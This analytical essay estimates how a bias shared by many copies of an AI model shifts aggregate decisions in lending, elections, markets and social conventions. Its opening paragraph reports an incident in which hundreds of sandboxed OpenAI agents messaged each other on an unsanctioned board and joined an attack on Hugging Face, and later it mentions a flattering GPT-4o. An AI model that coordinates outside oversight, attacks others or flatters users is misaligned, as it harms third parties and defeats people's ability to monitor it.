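The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a much larger case of OpenAI's agents acting alike, but the agents also messaged each other, so it is hard to separate likeness from coordination. Greenblatt, who investigated the incident with METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (a closed-off test environment). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them (about 58%) took part in the attack.

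The 700 agents that made the same bad choice could read one another's messages, so a proposal from one could draw in others, as it might among people with little in common. Their number would be strong evidence of a shared disposition if each had acted alone. The count of participants also doesn't distinguish agents that refused from agents that never saw the proposal. A cleaner test would put many copies in the same tempting situation with no way to communicate and count how many gave in.

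### A lean too small to see in one decision

These results are consistent with decisions depending almost entirely on context. An applicant's income affects a loan decision far more than a model's habits do, and in the shopping calculation the agreement beyond chance was never above 0.1.

Even when context dominates every decision, the weights can skew the total. In an invented example, a lender asks a model only about applications so finely balanced that a fair process would approve half of them, and something in the weights raises the chance of approval to 51%. Two copies given the same application would agree 50.02% of the time instead of 50%, so ρ is 0.0004. Testers who looked only at how often copies agree would need about 25 million pairs of decisions to detect the bias.

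Differences between applicants average out over many decisions, but a lean of one percentage point towards approval, shared by every copy, does not. Over 10,000 applications, chance typically moves the approval rate by half a percentage point, so the lean is only just visible. Over a million, chance moves the rate by about 0.05 points, and the lean adds 10,000 approvals.

The lean is easy to find only when someone knows that the fair rate is 50%, and for most real decisions nobody knows the fair rate. A lender whose approval rate rises by one percentage point will probably attribute the increase to better applicants. OpenAI had a similar problem with the new GPT-4o, because its tests showed that users liked the model but included no measure of how much flattery was normal.

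Context cancels a bias that the copies share when it reverses the bias in some cases. For example, a shop might shuffle the products on its page, or one lender's instructions might make the model stricter while another's make it more generous. Averaging over different instructions doesn't remove a bias that points the same way under all of them.

Copies also often share context, which makes their decisions more alike than shared weights alone would. A firm that sells one screening tool to many employers may give every copy the same system prompt. Agents that search the web for the same thing tend to read the same top results.

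Outsiders can deliberately give many copies the same context. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but about a quarter produced large gains, including 22 points for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was shopping. A seller that finds wording that makes GPT-4.1 choose its product more often can show that wording to every GPT-4.1 agent that visits the page.

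## At what share a common bias moves the total

In the loan example, the model decided every application, and a lean of one percentage point added 10,000 approvals per million applications, while chance typically moved the total by about 500. Usually a model decides only some cases, and people, older software and rival models decide the rest. The share it needs before its lean shows in the total depends on how the decisions combine. Loan approvals add up, an election turns a small difference in votes into a complete win or loss, and a habit such as which word to use can spread because people copy one another.

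### Why quirks average out and a tilt doesn't

Take a domain with N yes-or-no decisions, of which one model makes a share s. Its tilt, d, is how much more often it chooses yes than the people it replaced would have on the same cases. The model then moves the overall rate of yes decisions by

shift = s × d

If a model makes 10% of the decisions in a domain and its bias raises the rate of one outcome by 2 percentage points in those decisions, the overall rate rises by 0.2 points, whether the domain has ten thousand decisions or a hundred million.

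Independent quirks shrink as the domain grows. One loan officer is stricter on Mondays and another has a soft spot for applicants from her home town, and over enough cases these mostly cancel. If each decision is as likely to go one way as the other, and none affects the rest, the overall rate typically strays from 50% by

chance variation = 0.5 ÷ √N

The standard deviation measures the chance variation in the rate, which stays within two standard deviations of its expected value about 95% of the time. Making a hundred times as many decisions cuts the chance variation to a tenth but does not change the tilt. Setting the shift equal to two standard deviations gives the smallest share at which a tilt would stand out from chance, 1 ÷ (d × √N), where d is the size of the tilt and N is the number of decisions.

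| Decisions in the domain | Chance variation in the rate | Share at which a 2-point tilt stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.05 points | 5% |
| 100 million | 0.005 points | 0.5% |

There is no single share at which a bias starts to matter, because a bias too small to stand out in the total still changes decisions. If a model decides 10% of 10,000 loan applications, a 2-point bias toward approval gives 20 more people a loan, and nobody could detect that from the total.

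When the model only advises, d is the number of decisions it turned from no to yes, minus the number it turned from yes to no, divided by all the decisions in its share. So a model can change many decisions without any tilt if the changes in each direction cancel out, as may have happened on many questions with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The effective number of deciders

Often nobody knows beforehand which way a model leans. In that case, the useful question is how unpredictable the total becomes when copies of that model make many of the decisions.

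Suppose there are n deciders. Each one's choice has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and any two choices have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has n terms of σ², one for each decider, and n × (n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each decider paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent deciders has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent deciders:

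m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A million copies with ρ = 0.01 are equivalent to 1,000,000 ÷ 10,001, or about 100, independent copies. A billion copies would also be equivalent to about 100, because the formula approaches 1 ÷ ρ as the number of copies grows.

A correlation of only 0.01 between copies' decisions results if all copies share either a 55% or a 45% chance of choosing yes, with both equally likely. In general, a shared lean of d from an even split, equally likely in either direction, gives a correlation of ρ = 4d². The table applies this formula to a million copies.

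| Lean of every copy, direction unknown | ρ | Effective number of deciders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 points | 0.04 | 25 |
| 25 points | 0.25 | 4 |

The formula also implies a limit on what a company gains by asking many copies the same question and averaging their answers. With ρ = 0.04, a hundred copies are equivalent to about 20 independent opinions, and a million copies to about 25.

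If copies make a share s of the decisions, the average correlation across the whole domain is s²ρ, because the probability that two randomly chosen deciders are both copies is s². With a 10% share and ρ = 0.01, a very large domain varies like 10,000 independent deciders, compared with 100 at a 100% share. Halving the share quadruples that number. This is a reason to worry much more about a model with 40% of a domain than about one with 4%, even if both have the same lean.

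### Elections

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 how much power a small bloc has in a majority vote if everyone else votes at random. Among 100 million voters who each toss a coin, the winner's margin is typically around 10,000 votes, the square root of 100 million. If a bloc of 20,000 people, 0.02% of the electorate, all vote for one candidate, the average margin moves to two standard deviations in that candidate's favour, and the candidate wins about 98% of the time.

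This can happen even if no one obeys a model. If 10 million of the voters asked a chatbot for advice, and its answers raised their chance of choosing the candidate from 50% to 50.1%, the margin would move by the same 20,000 votes.

Real voters don't behave like independent coin flips. If they did, large elections would nearly always end within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50–50. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If votes were independent, a state's margin would shrink in proportion to n^−0.5, where n is its number of voters. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16. In American legislative elections and European national ones, the exponent was also much closer to zero than to −0.5.

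Gelman and colleagues then removed the swings that affect many voters at once. They shifted each year's results so that the national vote was evenly split, and shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The best-fitting power became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if people vote independently. So recessions, scandals and regional loyalties had kept large elections from being close.

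With a realistic swing in the vote, a bloc must be far larger than Penrose calculated to have the same effect. Gelman and colleagues use a standard error of 3 points for a party's vote share in one example and 5 points in another, and report errors of about 3.5 points for a model that forecast state results. If the candidates are level in the forecast and the standard error is 3 points, the vote share among a hundred million voters varies as much as it would among about 280 independent voters. The bloc of 20,000 then raises its candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%, compared with 98% in Penrose's calculation. To win 98% of the time, the bloc would need about 11% of all voters, or about 17% if the standard error were 5 points.

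A model that reached 10% of voters and shifted them by 5 points would move the result by half a point. In a level race with a 3-point standard error, that would raise its favoured candidate's chance of winning to about 57%. If the model consistently favoured incumbents, for example, it would win them about seven extra races in every hundred such races, though nobody could tell from any single race.

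The effect depends heavily on how close the race is. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), a blog post by Gelman, describes an argument by Ord that one vote's chance of deciding an election can't be much below 1 divided by the number of voters, unless the result is practically certain in advance. But if the forecast is 60% to 40%, again with a 3-point error, the half-point shift changes the winner less than once in 3,000 elections (arithmetic). Since campaigns and voters pay most attention to close races, people may also consult chatbots more in those races, where a tilt could matter.

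### A few large models among many deciders

Economists have faced a similar question about firms. A country has millions of them, and if each has good and bad years of its own, these should cancel, so that only events that hit every firm could move the whole economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, argues that firms are too unequal in size for this to work. In his basic model,

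volatility of the total = σ × h

where σ is the typical size of one firm's own shocks, and h is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. A million equal firms with yearly shocks of 12% would make the economy vary by only 0.012% a year. Gabaix instead calculated h from the sales of real American firms in 2008 and got 5.3%, which gives 0.63%. He thinks that standard amplification within the economy can bring this up to the 1.7% typical of business cycles. By his estimate, shocks peculiar to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in output growth.

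Part of his reasoning fits AI models even better than firms. If Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones are exposed to the same shocks as the old ones, so the company's percentage swings don't get smaller. New copies of a model have almost exactly the same bias as the existing ones because they run on the same weights.

For models, replace each firm's share of sales with each model's share of decisions. Five models that each make 2% of all decisions give

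h = √(5 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.045

which is close to the American economy's 0.053, although the five models make only a tenth of the decisions. It doesn't follow that they would shake the total as much as large firms do. A strike can halve a firm's output for a year, whereas a model's tilt might change a few decisions in every hundred. With typical tilts of 5 points, in directions that have nothing to do with each other, the five models would move the total by about 0.22 points. They would need tilts of about 14 points to produce Gabaix's 0.63.

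If AI made 10% of the decisions in some domain, h would also depend on how those decisions were divided among models. It would be 0.10 if one model made them all, and 0.014 if fifty models made equal shares. Assuming people followed every model equally often, h would be about 0.06 if those decisions were as concentrated as Americans' chatbot prompts, and 0.034 if they were as concentrated as use of providers on OpenRouter.

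These figures assume that the models' tilts are independent, but the evidence on shared mistakes makes that doubtful. If the tilts of every pair of the five models had a correlation of 0.5, the effective h would rise from 0.045 to 0.077. If all five always had the same tilt, it would be 0.10, as with a single model.

The size of the domain also matters. Building on Gabaix's work, di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why small countries have more volatile economies. Something similar could happen in a small country whose courts or tax office adopted one model, since there would be few other decision-makers to dilute the model's bias.

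### Conventions

So far a model's influence has grown in proportion to its share. Conventions can behave differently, because people adopt them to match one another. A spelling or greeting is useful only if others use it too. Once enough people have switched, the rest have a reason to follow.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies this with a simple mathematical model. Each person has a list containing opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one opinion from their list to a listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that one. Otherwise, the listener adds it to their list. At the start, everyone holds only B except a committed group that always voices A and never changes.

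When the committed group is below about 9.8% of the population, B survives, and even just below that threshold about 65% of people still hold B alone. Above it, everyone ends up with A. The change is abrupt because people who hold both opinions voice A half the time, which helps the committed group convert others. Chance will eventually convert any finite population, but below the threshold the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of people, so in practice a population of millions would never convert. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population.

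*Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) describes several other models with this kind of threshold, but their thresholds vary widely. Observers of women's entry into corporate leadership have suggested a threshold of 30 to 40%, while some researchers claim that minorities of 0.3% have set off large changes in language and behaviour.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed each pair the same face, and paid them if they typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates joined and kept using a different one.

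The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Minorities of 25 to 27% won over between 72 and 100% of the others. In one comparison, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed. Centola and colleagues say that the 25% threshold isn't universal and that their results disagree with models that put it at 10%. The difference probably comes partly from how people change their minds. In Xie and colleagues' model, a person can add a new opinion after one conversation, whereas Centola and colleagues' participants seemed to weigh roughly their last dozen rounds before switching.

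A bias of a few points does not make a model's copies a committed minority, which would have to keep to one option whatever others did. Within a conversation, a model usually gives way, and will adopt a user's spelling if asked. But the next conversation starts from the same weights, normally without any memory of the correction. It may go on using a word in millions of conversations until its developer changes the model, whereas a person whose friends keep correcting the word will probably drop it. So across many conversations, a habit in the weights could act much like commitment, although nobody seems to have tested this with people.

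### When the agents are copies of one model

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) replaced the people with language models. Groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, played a similar game with letters of the alphabet as names. Each agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 for failing, and saw only its own last five rounds. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, yet every group settled on one letter.

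Some letters won far more often than others, even in models with no detectable preference at the start. The researchers traced how this happened with the letters Q and M in Meta's Llama 3.1:

- In the first round, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which chance could easily explain.
- In the second, they chose it 48.7% of the time. Agents that had matched almost always kept their letter, and those that had failed almost always switched.
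- In the third, they chose it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

After that, agents met M more and more often, and groups came to agree on it. Testing copies one at a time would have missed this bias, because it appeared only when agents reacted to each other's choices.

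Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed to change a group's choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The 2% came from a group of 48, which works out to a single agent. When Llama 3.1 groups started with the weaker letter, they switched to the stronger one with no committed agents at all. The tipping point depended mostly on whether the committed agents used the letter the copies already favored.

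Critics argue that this behaviour can't be told apart from "data leakage", in which models repeat what they read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the result but agrees that more work is needed. Memorised descriptions could explain why the groups reach agreement, but they seem less likely to explain why one model prefers M after two failures, or why the tipping point differs so much between models. The bigger limitation is probably that the groups were small, the models are now old, and every agent in a group was the same model. These results don't show how a mixed population of people and several models would behave.

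### Why an average share misleads

A model's average share of decisions gives every decision equal weight, but many have an obvious answer. Suppose a lender receives a million applications, of which 600,000 are clearly good, 350,000 are clearly bad, and 50,000 could go either way. If staff settle the obvious ones and send the rest to a model that approves 60% of them where people would approve half, the model decides 5% of applications and adds 5,000 approvals. If the same model decided all million applications and treated the obvious cases as the staff would have, it would also add 5,000, because only the close cases leave room for discretion.

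In voting bodies, power can differ even more from share. Gelman and colleagues give an example with four jurisdictions that cast 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, so that 15 votes form a majority. Any two of the three larger jurisdictions can win together, so the one with 21% of the votes has as much power as the one with 41%. The smallest has 7% of the votes but no power, because its 2 votes can never change the outcome. A model that advised only the committee members who might change their minds could have far more influence than the share of members it advised would suggest.

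Averages over a year also hide sudden changes. People can adapt to a stable bias, as a shop might if it knew that AI agents prefer the top row of a page. But an update changes the bias in every copy at about the same time. Suppose AI agents make 10% of the purchases in a market, and an update cuts one seller's portion of them from 20% to 5%. The seller loses 1.5 percentage points of the whole market. If it had 10% of all sales before the update, its sales immediately fall by 15%, even though agents still make 10% of purchases. In financial markets, where prices react within seconds, even a small group of traders that sells on the same signal can move a price before others step in.

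A minority's influence on opinion also depends on timing. In the simulations described in *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), a small committed minority has almost no influence while a network firmly agrees. When that agreement breaks down, members become sensitive to each other's views over long distances, and the same minority can win over the whole network. By analogy, a chatbot's bias might have little effect in an ordinary year and a large effect in the first weeks of a pandemic or a bank run, when people are undecided and all asking at once.

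Finally, a small bias can compound when decisions build on earlier ones. Suppose a model decides at each of five stages of a career, from the first interview to the last promotion, and gives one group a 48% chance of passing where others have 50%. About 18% fewer people from that group reach the top than would with equal chances, because 0.96 (48/50) to the fifth power is 0.815.

Feedback works in a similar way. A programming model might recommend one software library slightly too often, which leads to more example code for that library, which in turn makes people and later models choose it more. If a fraction g of each round's shift carries over into the next, the total shift settles at

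(s × d) ÷ (1 − g)

If g, the strength of the influence that earlier choices have on later ones, is 0.5, the shift is twice as large as it would be without that influence. At 0.9 it is ten times as large. If g reaches 1, the shift keeps growing until nearly everyone has switched, as happens when a new convention replaces an old one. A small share of decisions can therefore have a large effect where g is high, but g is usually unknown.

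### What pushes back

The most obvious protection against a common bias is for people to notice and correct it. An auditor who knows the fair rate needs about 10,000 of the model's decisions to find a tilt of 1 percentage point, and about a million to find a tilt of 0.1 points (1 ÷ d², where d is the tilt as a fraction). Auditors therefore tend to find large tilts early, while small ones, which matter most in the largest domains, can last for years. Correction also takes time. A lender that finds and removes a tilt after three months cuts the year's shift to a quarter of what it would have been, but a country can't easily rerun an election that a tilt has affected.

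People also resist a convention they don't share. In Centola and colleagues' groups with minorities below 25%, a few participants switched to the new name, but all of them switched back during the trials. However, people don't always correct a bias they notice, since sellers can profit from wording that shopping agents favour.

Opposite tilts in rival models can cancel out. If two models each make 10% of the decisions and tilt 3 points in opposite directions, the total doesn't move. If they tilt in the same direction, it moves by 0.6 points. If their directions are unrelated, the tilts partly cancel, and the shift in the total has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. Divisions between people may do more to protect conventions. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which partisan divisions make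 it harder for a committed group to overturn a consensus.

In the same simulations, activists who communicated much more than others needed about a tenth as many people as a randomly chosen committed group to have the same effect. A chatbot that talks to millions of people a day communicates far more than any activist, so counting each copy as one person may greatly understate the copies' influence. Dividing Xie and colleagues' 10% threshold by ten would give about 1%, though that combines two models with different assumptions.

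Rules can also cap the share of decisions any one model makes. If a public agency lets no model draft more than a quarter of its decisions, a model with a 4-point tilt can move the agency's total by at most 1 point. The cap fails if the other models lean the same way, or if it limits each supplier's share instead of the share decided by each set of weights. If the models' tilts are independent, a cap helps less than its size suggests. A 25% cap on each model keeps h at or below 0.5, and halving that limit would take a cap of about 6%. A cap also leads to more mistakes if the model it holds back makes fewer than the alternatives.

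### The thresholds side by side

The table's last column relies on rough estimates, such as 8.5% of coding choices for Anthropic's models and 2% of adults' considered decisions for ChatGPT. No comparable figure exists for votes, loans or hiring. Where a threshold depends on the size of the bias, that size is mostly unknown too.

| Mechanism | Share needed | Key assumption | Do present shares reach it? |
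|---|---|---|---|
| A tilt stands out from chance among a million decisions | 5% with a 2-point tilt, 0.5% with a 20-point tilt | Everyone else decides independently | Probably in programming; unknown for loans and hiring |
| A bloc wins 98% of coin-toss elections with 100 million voters | 0.02%, all voting one way | Voters are independent, which Gelman and colleagues' data contradict | Possibly, but real elections don't work this way |
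| A bloc wins 98% of realistic level elections | 11 to 17%, all voting one way | The vote share has a standard error of 3 to 5 points | Very unlikely |
| A tilt changes the winner in one level election out of fifteen | 10% of voters, with a 5-point tilt | The vote share has a standard error of 3 points | Unknown; the number of users is large enough, but nobody knows how many ask about voting |
| Several models together are nearly as concentrated as large American firms | Five models with 2% each | The models' tilts are independent | Yes in programming, where Anthropic's models alone may exceed it; unclear elsewhere |
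| A convention flips in Xie and colleagues' model | About 10%, perhaps 1% for a very talkative minority | The minority never changes and others change easily | Close in programming, if copies act as committed |
| A convention flips in Centola and colleagues' experiment | About 25% | People gain by matching each other, in groups of 20 to 30 | Not on present estimates for any one model |
| A convention flips in groups of copies of one model | 2 to 67%, or no committed agents at all | Every agent is the same, older model | Possible inside a company's own group of agents; untested elsewhere |
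| A model settles the close cases | Any share that contains most of them | Staff or rules decide the obvious cases correctly | Plausible where staff use a model only for hard cases; unknown |
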